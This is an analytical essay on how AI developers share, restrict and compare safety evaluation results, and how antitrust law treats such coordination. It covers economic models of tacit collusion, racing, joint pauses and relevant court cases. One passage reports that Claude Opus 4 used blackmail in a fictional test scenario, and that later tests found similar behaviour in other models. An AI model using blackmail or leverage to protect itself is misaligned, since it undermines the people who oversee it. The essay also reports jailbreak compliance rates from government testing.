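Government testers receive results from several developers. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to share their models with the British and American institutes, although no rule required them to. There is no public sign that either institute passes one developer's confidential results to another.

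The institutes have sometimes withheld the names of the models they test. In May 2024, the UK institute published results for five models identified only by colour. That December, it and its American counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that named the comparison models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test.

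Developers also publish some government findings themselves, as Anthropic did with the UK institute's finding about Claude Mythos 5, and this lets them choose what to emphasize. Customers who rely on these reports may learn less about the findings than the developer did.

A government tester could strengthen coordination if it privately told each developer how its rivals had scored. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that firms that exchange information privately have an incentive to misreport, so a government agency that enforces accurate reporting could be ideal for them. Container shipping companies once tried to solve this problem themselves by proposing an agreement on transatlantic rates with an enforcement body that could inspect members' records and fine them $100,000 to $150,000 for a breach.

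### Why keep some results private?

Developers have good reasons to share some findings with each other before anyone else. The most obvious is that publishing them could help attackers. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce dangerous instructions, which the tester should not publish whatever the benefit to customers.

Speed is another reason. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the developer that finds it can warn the others in a day, while preparing a public report might take weeks. Customers benefit from the repairs even if they never hear about the problem.

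Private sharing may also make developers more candid. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a fictional test scenario. Much of the news coverage treated this as a fault in Claude, but later tests found similar behaviour in other developers' models. A company that expects to be singled out may test less or describe its results vaguely. However, a company that wants to hide poor results could make the same argument for private sharing, and Anthropic published its findings anyway.

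Sharing safety methods can even make coordination on low effort harder, because it lowers the cost of high effort, c. In the example, the threshold with quick detection is 1 − c/s. At s = 40, reducing c from 30 to 20 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, and reducing it to 10 raises the threshold to 0.75. A private channel that sped up detection but also greatly reduced c could therefore leave developers less able to coordinate on low effort.

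Sharing would spread existing safeguards faster but might weaken the commercial incentive to develop new ones. The Justice Department warns that firms have less reason to invest in innovation if rivals can quickly copy it. This concern matters less for safeguards that customers wouldn't have paid for anyway, such as those against biological weapons.

### Would anonymity help?

Anonymizing results makes them less useful to rivals, but it also makes them nearly useless to customers. Learning that the average model resists 92 percent of attacks, for example, doesn't tell a buyer which model to choose.

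When there are only a few developers, an average can also show that one of them has improved. Suppose attacks succeed 8 percent of the time against each of four developers' models, and one developer reduces its rate to 4 percent. The average falls to 7 percent. The other three know their own scores have not changed, so they can infer that somebody has improved. In the safety example, developers punish an improvement by increasing their own effort, so they don't need to know who was responsible. Random variation in the tests would make the inference less certain, and larger changes would be easier to spot.

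The Agri Stats settlement includes rules meant to limit such inferences. Many of the statistics must combine data from at least three processors, with none accounting for more than 70 percent of the data. Buyers can also purchase price reports from Agri Stats' subsidiary, and new categories in those reports need data from at least five processors. A similar rule might leave little to report about frontier AI, because so few companies develop the most capable models. The timing of a change in the combined results could also identify a developer that had just released a new model.

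### When should customers see the results?

A promise to publish eventually does little for competition if rivals have caught up by then. Suppose a private channel tells developers about an improvement at once, but a rival needs four periods to match it. Until the rival catches up, the developer that improved gains at the rate of s = 40 before customers see the results and s = 70 afterwards.

| When customers see the results | Patience threshold |
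|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.87 |
| After two periods | 0.81 |
| After four periods or later | 0.71 |

If publication takes four periods, the threshold is the same as if the results stayed private. A fixed delay of a few months might therefore be reasonable for a safeguard that takes years to copy, but too long for one that rivals can copy in weeks.

Delaying what *rivals* see has the opposite effect. The Agri Stats settlement requires data about production decisions to be at least 90 days old, twice as long as for most other data, because processors could use newer data to monitor each other's output. In AI, delaying urgent warnings would be dangerous, so a delay makes more sense for routine comparisons of developers' effort. It would also achieve little for released models that rivals can test themselves.

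### Reporting dangers without revealing effort

Developers can learn what they need to fix from a channel for urgent dangers without getting a full picture of each other's safety work. Suppose s is 40 and, without the channel, a developer has a 10 percent chance per period of noticing that its rival has increased its effort. By Overgaard and Møllgaard's formula for uncertain detection, the threshold is 0.77. If warnings about vulnerabilities raised the chance to 20 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.63. If developers also shared staffing figures, budgets and full test results, and the chance rose to 90 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.27.

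Sharing plans carries a different risk from sharing past results, because plans help firms reach an understanding, while past results help them check whether anyone has broken it. Overgaard and Møllgaard report that laboratory experiments strongly suggest that communication about intentions helps firms coordinate, but the evidence is less clear for communication about past behaviour.

U.S. airlines managed such communication without a meeting, through a shared fare database. An airline could announce that a discount would end on a certain date, wait to see whether its rivals did the same, and withdraw the announcement if they didn't, losing no sales in the meantime. One such exchange ended with the airlines raising some of their cheapest fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes. The airlines later settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to stop using these end dates.

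Developers could negotiate over safety in much the same way by privately exchanging provisional plans for testing budgets, release dates or the safeguards they expected to drop. They don't need to share such plans to warn a rival that its model has a dangerous flaw.

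## Would coordination make AI safer or less safe?

Coordination on price harms buyers, but coordination on safety could help or harm the public, depending on how much safety effort developers hold each other to. Restricting comparisons of safety evaluations can make it easier for developers to sustain a low shared standard and harder to sustain a high one.

### Two games

In the safety example so far, developers keep their safety effort low, and one breaks from the others by making its model safer and advertising that. In a second game, they keep their effort high, and one breaks from the others by quietly cutting corners. It might skip some tests or let its engineers use a new model before securing it.

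Suppose in the second game each developer earns 100 if both put in high effort and 70 if both cut corners, while a developer that cuts corners alone earns 140 until the other notices. Both earn more when both put in high effort because a serious accident at either company could bring lawsuits and strict regulation on both. These are the same numbers as Salop's, so the patience threshold is again 40/70, or about 0.57.

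A developer that departs by making its model safer wins customers only if they find out. A restriction on comparing evaluations reduces the gain from being safer, and if that gain falls from 70 to 40, the threshold in the first game drops to 0.25. In the second game, a developer that cuts corners gains most if nobody finds out, and a restriction may hide the cheating for longer. If it lengthened the detection lag from one period to four, the threshold would rise to 0.57^(1/4), or 0.87.

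| | Holding to low effort | Holding to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns if both hold to it | 100 | 100 |
| How a developer departs | Makes its model safer and advertises it | Cuts corners quietly |
| Each earns after the other responds | 70 | 70 |
| Main effect of a restriction | Fewer customers reward the safer model | Rivals take longer to notice |
| Threshold without a restriction | 0.57 | 0.57 |
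| Threshold with a restriction | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Developers that value next period's dollar at 65 cents could sustain either level without the restriction but only the low one with it.

The contrast is smaller if rivals also take four periods to notice an improvement. The threshold in the first game is then 0.71, so the restriction hinders both kinds of coordination, but it still hinders the useful kind more. A private channel that restored quick detection would lower the thresholds to 0.25 and 0.57, which would help developers keep to whichever level they had settled on.

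The figure of 0.87 is based on the assumption that developers rely on public comparisons to catch each other. But they can test released models themselves, and public comparisons reveal little about internal work. A restriction would probably lengthen the lag most where outside testers have access that rivals lack, such as when a government institute tests a model before release.

### When is high effort worth it to developers?

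The second game applies only if developers earn more when both make high effort than when both make low effort. In the first game they earn less, because high effort costs each of them 30 and brings no new customers to the industry. But suppose shared low effort also exposed each developer to expected accident losses of 60 per period. Each would then earn 40 if both made low effort and 70 if both made high effort, so they would want to coordinate on high effort.

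If developers' own expected loss were only 20, they would still prefer low effort, even if the expected harm to everyone else were 500. The kind of coordination developers want therefore depends on how much of the harm falls on them, and high effort could make the public much better off when it would not benefit developers.

Companies may be playing both games at once. Competition over reliability, which customers have reason to pay for, resembles the first game. Preventing a catastrophe may be closer to the second, because one could ruin every developer.

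Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied when two firms that care only about profit would hold back. Each chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain restraint, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, so the firms may race even though both would do at least as well by holding back.

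Restraint is more profitable for both firms only if the yearly risk of disaster is considerable. By their formula, the risk must be at least (1 − g) × G, where G is the yearly growth in profits when both firms race and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the firms would accept a risk of up to about 10 percent a year. They would accept less if they also cared about the harm to others.

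Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint was harder to sustain when firms could hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded. The longer detection lag in the second game had the same effect, but there the firms hid safety effort rather than capability.

### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

Developers who know more about their rivals are not always more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

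A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
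| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that does not know its own strength cannot tell when cutting corners would win the race. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With e = 1, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information in the first row and less dangerous in the second.

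*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so a state with a better score is more likely to win but not certain to. The paper calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the paper's main illustration, it becomes more dangerous once one of two evenly matched states could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by lowering its safety by 0.1.

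Their historical cases illustrate both dangers. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and American officials wrongly believed that they were far behind. The United States had built 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. But the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close in the space race, and the Americans hurried to catch up. A few chosen cases can show that both effects are possible, but not which is more common.

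In both models, the information is about capability, not safety effort. The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other's choices, so they have no way to coordinate tacitly. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research. The models therefore do not imply that publishing comparisons of safeguards would be dangerous. They are more relevant to tests of dangerous capabilities, since rivals can also learn how advanced an AI system is from a report that it can break into a well-defended network.

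*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines how a developer that finds evidence its model is dangerous decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets others prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but it also suggests that the developer is ahead, so a rival may speed up. The most advanced developers have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often.

In the model, rewarding a developer for issuing warnings also makes its rival speed up more often. Up to a point, doubling the total benefit that the developer gets from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. If the developer's only benefit is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce that risk overall, because it would keep quiet if they didn't. With outside rewards,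 it may issue warnings that raise the risk. New customers might be such a reward, which would be a reason for caution about advertising dangerous capabilities, but not about advertising safeguards.

Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up. This gives developers a reason to keep some capability results private even when they publish comparisons of their safeguards.

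It is hard to tell how often real developers react this way. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software vulnerabilities. Ding notes, however, that nobody can tell from public records whether the warning was the cause. A clearer example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

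In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also became less safe when they fell behind and safer when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified laboratory game, so they are only suggestive about companies. They fit the second game, in which cutting corners leads others to do the same.

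### Agreements on quality and agreements on output

Developers could also agree openly on how much to invest in safety. Research on environmental agreements gives a reason to doubt that this would help. In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) modelled two firms whose customers will pay more for sustainable products. The firms first invest in making their products more sustainable, then choose how much to produce. The table applies their formulas to moderately similar products, with investment under ordinary competition set to 100.

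| What the firms agree on | Investment in sustainability |
|---|---|
| Output only | 123 |
| Nothing | 100 |
| Investment and output | 74 |
| Investment only | 70 |

When the firms choose their investments together, each takes into account that its improvements would draw customers away from the other, so both invest less. When they agree only on output, they can no longer compete by selling more, so they compete harder on sustainability. Buyers may still lose from an output agreement. In this example, they end up about 24 percent worse off than under competition because they buy less at higher prices. A follow-up, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, found that output agreements that benefit consumers are unprofitable for the firms, so they would have no reason to make them.

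The result on investment probably applies to AI reliability, which customers value and can win business from rivals. It applies less well to preventing catastrophes, because Schinkel and Spiegel leave out harm to people who don't buy the product, and because their result can reverse when one firm's investment also helps the other. In the example, an agreement on investment raises it above the competitive level if improving one product raises what people will pay for the other by more than a quarter as much as it raises what they will pay for the improved product. AI safety could have spillovers of this size, since a disaster caused by one developer might turn customers against all of them.

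Much also depends on who chooses the level of safety. The firms in the model pick the investment that maximises their joint profit. If an independent body set a minimum level, developers could not use the agreement to lower it, though they might lobby for a lower one.

The closest AI equivalent of an output agreement would be a joint slowdown. By the same logic, developers that released fewer models might compete harder on the quality of each one. But customers may pay more readily for capability than for safety, so the extra investment could go into capability, which the slowdown was supposed to restrain.

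### Pausing together

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop developing similar models.
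4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds agreed in advance.

Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. In the second game, the tests and notifications would shorten the detection lag, and the shared pause would keep a cautious developer from falling behind.

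The scheme also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for dangers, since a failed test would stop their own work. An auditor would reduce this problem and would not need to publish comparisons. However, the auditor's private reports, like any private channel, could help developers keep their safety effort low in areas the scheme did not cover.

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, made the best-known offer to take part in a pause. In *When AI builds itself*, the institute reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. It warned that AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that people could lose control of them. The institute wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

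The institute wrote that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is an expectation, not a binding commitment. Like the adjustment clauses in developers' safety policies, it makes one company's caution depend on what its rivals do.

The institute argued that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead but accomplish little else. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that no company could credibly slow down alone. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month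 pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Verification would be hard. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer has an enormous incentive to continue in secret. If inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of catching a secret training run in each period, the threshold in the second game would be 0.93.

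The threshold also assumes that the others can punish a developer that cheats by resuming development, which reduces its profit to 70. If a secret training run gave the cheating developer a lasting lead worth 110 per period, it would do better than the 100 it would earn by keeping to the pause, however patient it was. Inspectors would have to catch it before it gained that lead. This requirement is much stricter than for a price agreement, because a firm that undercuts its rivals for a few months usually gains no permanent advantage.

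### Would a pause protect incumbents?

Some critics think such proposals serve the companies making them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public that same week. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics saw the company's warnings as a possible business strategy. But Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

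The timing is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also need to raise money. The critics' stronger argument is that a pause could benefit the leading companies. These companies could keep selling their existing models while spending less on training new ones, and smaller rivals might have to stop before they caught up. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

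The payoffs in the second game fit either view. Developers may earn 100 instead of 70 because they avoid disasters, or because they no longer have to compete so hard. A company's willingness to join a pause does not show which reason matters more to it.

Supporters reply that the proposal has backing from companies that are normally fierce rivals. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that their agreement was a warning to take seriously. But rivals would also agree on a pause that raised their profits, so broad support does not resolve the critics' concern. The employees' request for government involvement matters more. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories didn't want a pause now, but wanted the option of one with support from a third party. An outside body could refuse a pause that had no safety justification, which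 companies acting alone would have less reason to do.

Other critics doubt that a pause would ever happen. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. But Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis voiced support for pacing AI development in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for it. Musk's support makes the prediction about him look less certain, though a company can easily voice support without slowing down.

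Felstead, who mainly examines whether antitrust law would allow a pause, favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. One such condition could let developers who are behind keep working, because a pause that stopped every developer where it was would preserve the leader's advantage. In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, the follower continues at full speed while the leader eventually stops and waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. Alaga and Schuett's scheme may allow something similar, since it stops work only on models that resemble the one that failed.

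## How does the law treat limits on comparison?

Under American, EU and UK law, an agreement among rivals not to compare their products is suspect, but a company can usually decide on its own to say nothing about its competitors. Whether a restriction on comparison is legal therefore depends largely on who imposes it. Frontier developers that agreed on a blanket ban would take a serious legal risk, even if they sincerely believed that comparisons were dangerous. A rule that only required comparisons to be accurate would be much easier to defend.

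### Agreements among developers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A narrow group of agreements, including those that fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Under an intermediate approach called a quick look, the court presumes harm if the danger to competition is obvious, and the companies have to justify what they did.

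An agreement not to compare safety results does not directly fix a price or limit output, so an American court would probably not hold it illegal per se. The court would then have to choose between quick-look review and the full rule of reason, and that choice could decide the case.

EU and UK law ban agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement that is harmful enough by its nature is a restriction "by object", and the authorities do not have to prove that it had any effect. The carmakers' understanding not to advertise recyclability was a restriction of this kind, which makes it an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers.

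Developers could still claim an exemption in Europe. They would have to show that their agreement improved products or promoted technical progress, that customers received a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction was indispensable and that enough competition remained. A blanket ban on comparisons would probably not be indispensable, because a rule requiring accurate comparisons would prevent most misleading claims.

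### Engineers and dentists

Two US Supreme Court decisions support different answers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against discussing prices with clients before they had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether this was true and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act, because so many ordinary products can cause serious harm.

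*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) concerned an ethics code that banned false or misleading advertisements. About three quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, and the FTC found that it also used the code against truthful advertisements. Dentists who advertised an across-the-board discount had to state their regular fee for each service. The association also treated claims about the quality of a dentist's work as likely to be misleading, because nobody could measure or verify them.

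The FTC condemned these limits, and an appeals court agreed after an abbreviated "quick look" analysis. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to four. It reasoned that patients know much less than dentists about dental care, so the limits might have protected them from misleading claims and improved competition, or had no effect on it. The FTC therefore needed stronger evidence of harm. The Supreme Court did not declare the limits lawful, but the FTC lost when the case returned to the appeals court because it had not proved that they harmed competition overall.

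### Which precedent is closer?

The engineers argued that competition itself was dangerous, while the dentists argued that their rules made competition work better. AI developers would be in much the same position as the engineers if they argued that comparisons help attackers or push companies to release models too quickly. They would be closer to the dentists if they argued that customers cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one.

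There is a reasonable case for following *California Dental*, because customers struggle to check safety claims and test scores can mislead them. A more recent case suggests that courts remain cautious about condemning limits on advertising. The online retailer 1-800 Contacts made agreements with rivals to keep the rivals' advertisements from appearing when people searched for its name. The FTC found the agreements unlawful, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2021, partly because the agreements had settled trademark disputes.

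The case for following *Professional Engineers* is stronger if developers ban all comparisons with named rivals, because such a ban would suppress accurate results along with misleading ones. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. They argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and endanger patients. The Supreme Court compared this argument to the engineers' defence and rejected it, even though the dentists were withholding information about quality rather than price.

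AI customers also have more help than dental patients, since independent testers publish results by name and large companies can hire specialists. *Professional Engineers* is therefore the closer precedent for a blanket ban on comparisons. *California Dental* fits better where rivals agree only on how to make a fair comparison, such as by using the same version of a test.

The choice of standard determines who has to prove what. There is little direct evidence that limits on comparison have made products worse, so an agreement that was not condemned under quick-look review might be upheld.

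Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI safety than to engineering, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. This argument supports an agreement to pause dangerous work better than an agreement not to compare results, because it is much less obvious that hiding which model is safest would prevent a catastrophe.

### Silence without an agreement

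Developers that independently avoid comparisons do not usually break the law, even if each knows that the others are doing the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and the US Supreme Court held that this parallel behaviour could not support a lawsuit without facts suggesting an agreement. Developers that describe only their own safeguards could also give innocent explanations, such as the cost of testing rivals' models or the risk of being sued.

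In the EU, parallel behaviour proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. But the law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. If a developer told its competitors at a private meeting that it planned to stop publishing comparisons, and they then stopped too, that could count as a concerted practice.

The FTC once tried to stop Ethyl and DuPont, the firms in Salop's example, from using facilitating practices they had adopted separately, including advance notice of price changes and most-favoured-customer clauses. It relied on a law that prohibits unfair methods of competition even when firms have made no agreement. An appeals court overturned the FTC's order in 1984 because the agency had not shown either that the firms had an anticompetitive purpose or that they lacked legitimate business reasons.

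A developer that decided on its own to stop making comparisons would probably have the same defence. Asking rivals to do the same would be riskier. The FTC has acted against companies for inviting competitors to collude even when the competitors did not accept, as it did with the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010.

Competition law is therefore hardest to apply to the tacit coordination that the theory describes. It can punish developers for agreeing to a restriction, but there may be no violation if each stays silent because it expects the others to do the same.

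### Contracts, benchmark rules and statutes

A developer's ban on benchmarking is usually part of a contract with a customer, not an agreement between competitors. American courts would judge it under the rule of reason, and it would be hard to challenge unless the developer had substantial market power. If several rivals agreed to put the same clause in their contracts, that agreement would be a separate legal problem.

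Consumer law may offer customers more help. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. Because it protects individuals, it would help a researcher with a personal account more than a business customer. It also has an exception for confidential commercial information. In 2003, a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause against publishing benchmark results or reviews without permission. The court found the wording deceptive, so the decision did not create a general right to publish benchmarks.

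A benchmark's rules can count as an agreement among competitors if those competitors control the organisation that sets them. A consortium could still defend a rule that keeps its own results accurate, such as a ban on publishing practice scores, but it would have more trouble defending one that stopped members from using other benchmarks.

A statute avoids the Sherman Act problem because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, as Felstead notes about a legally required pause. However, an American law against truthful comparisons would probably violate the right to free speech. The Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices on that ground. Independent research would have stronger protection than advertising. In the EU, member states cannot impose stricter conditions on comparisons in advertisements than the EU's own rules do.

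### What advertising law requires

Advertising law offers a narrower alternative to banning comparisons. In a 1979 policy statement, the FTC encouraged advertisers to name competitors as long as the comparison was truthful and not deceptive. It also said that comparisons need no stronger evidence than other advertising claims, and asked industries to revise codes that required more.

EU Directive 2006/114/EC is more detailed. It allows a company to compare itself with a named rival if the advertisement is not misleading, covers products that meet the same needs, and objectively compares features that are relevant, verifiable and representative. The company must also avoid denigrating its rival or exploiting the rival's reputation unfairly. UK law has similar conditions. For a safety comparison, the main ones would have practical consequences:

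| Condition | What a developer would probably need |
|---|---|
| Products that meet the same needs | Models that customers would use for similar work, tested with the safeguards those customers receive |
| Objective and relevant features | A specific measure, such as how often weapons requests succeed, instead of a general claim to be "safer" |
| Representative features | Several tests, or a clear statement that the result covers only one kind of risk |
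| Verifiable features | The model versions, dates, settings and number of attempts, and a way for someone to check the result |
| Not misleading | Current results, including any unfavourable ones that would change a buyer's conclusion |

The closer two models' results are, the more testing it takes to show a difference. Suppose Gray Swan's success rates for chemical weapons requests, 1.4 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon, are the true ones. If attempts are independent, about 290 on each model would give a tester an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. If the rate against Gemini 4 Neon were 2.3 percent, the tester would need about 3,500 attempts on each model. A developer with a small lead might therefore need a lot of evidence before advertising it.

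Comparisons are difficult to verify because good tests often rely on secret questions. In 2006, in a case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's top court ruled that advertisers must tell people where and how they can check the details of a comparison. Customers who lack the skill to check can have someone else do it for them. An independent auditor with access to the secret questions might therefore satisfy the rule, though no court appears to have decided this for an AI benchmark.

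Competitors can enforce these standards by suing for false advertising under the US Lanham Act. If a developer advertises that tests prove its model is safer than a rival's, the rival can win by showing that the tests do not support the claim. As in Barigozzi and Peitz's model, the threat of a lawsuit can make honest comparisons more believable but may also deter some of them.

### Laws that require publication

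Some laws make comparison easier by requiring developers to publish safety information. The United States does not appear to have a general federal requirement of this kind, so most of its rules come from states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

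New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

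The EU's AI Act gives regulators more safety information than it gives customers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Those that follow a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act send detailed safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

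These laws would make it harder for developers to stop publishing altogether, but they do not require anyone to compare models. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so two developers could obey it and still publish results that no customer could compare. It also focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and has far fewer requirements about how reliably a model does a customer's own work.

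### The American inquiry

Developers that want to cooperate on safety have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies withdrew them because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

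On 23 February 2026, the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. They asked which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies it should cover, with comments due by 24 April. The agencies were still updating the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have issued a replacement since.

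Supporters of new guidance argue that uncertainty deters useful work even when the work is legal. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the harm is hard to see, because it consists mostly of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives an example from testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Foreign companies have been training models on the outputs of American ones to copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

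This is fairly direct evidence that legal worries affect what developers discuss, although it comes from an organisation whose members would benefit from more freedom. How much these worries affect joint safety testing is less clear. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 joint evaluation to released models for fear of regulators, but the companies could also have wanted to protect commercial secrets.

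Felstead wants Congress to protect safety collaboration by extending existing laws. One law it could extend is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. The act can also limit antitrust damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow, temporary and reviewable exception for restrictions that clearly reduce risk.

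The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies for safe harbours covering both AI security and AI safety, including problems such as models giving false answers. It argued that companies could then reduce risks themselves, with less need for strict regulation. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), from the Mercatus Center, which also favours free markets, recommended that the agencies ordinarily leave safety testing and technical standards alone, as long as companies do not use safety as a pretext for a cartel.

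### Doubts about an exemption

Ferguson supports guidelines but not an antitrust exemption for AI companies. After Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate a slowdown, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

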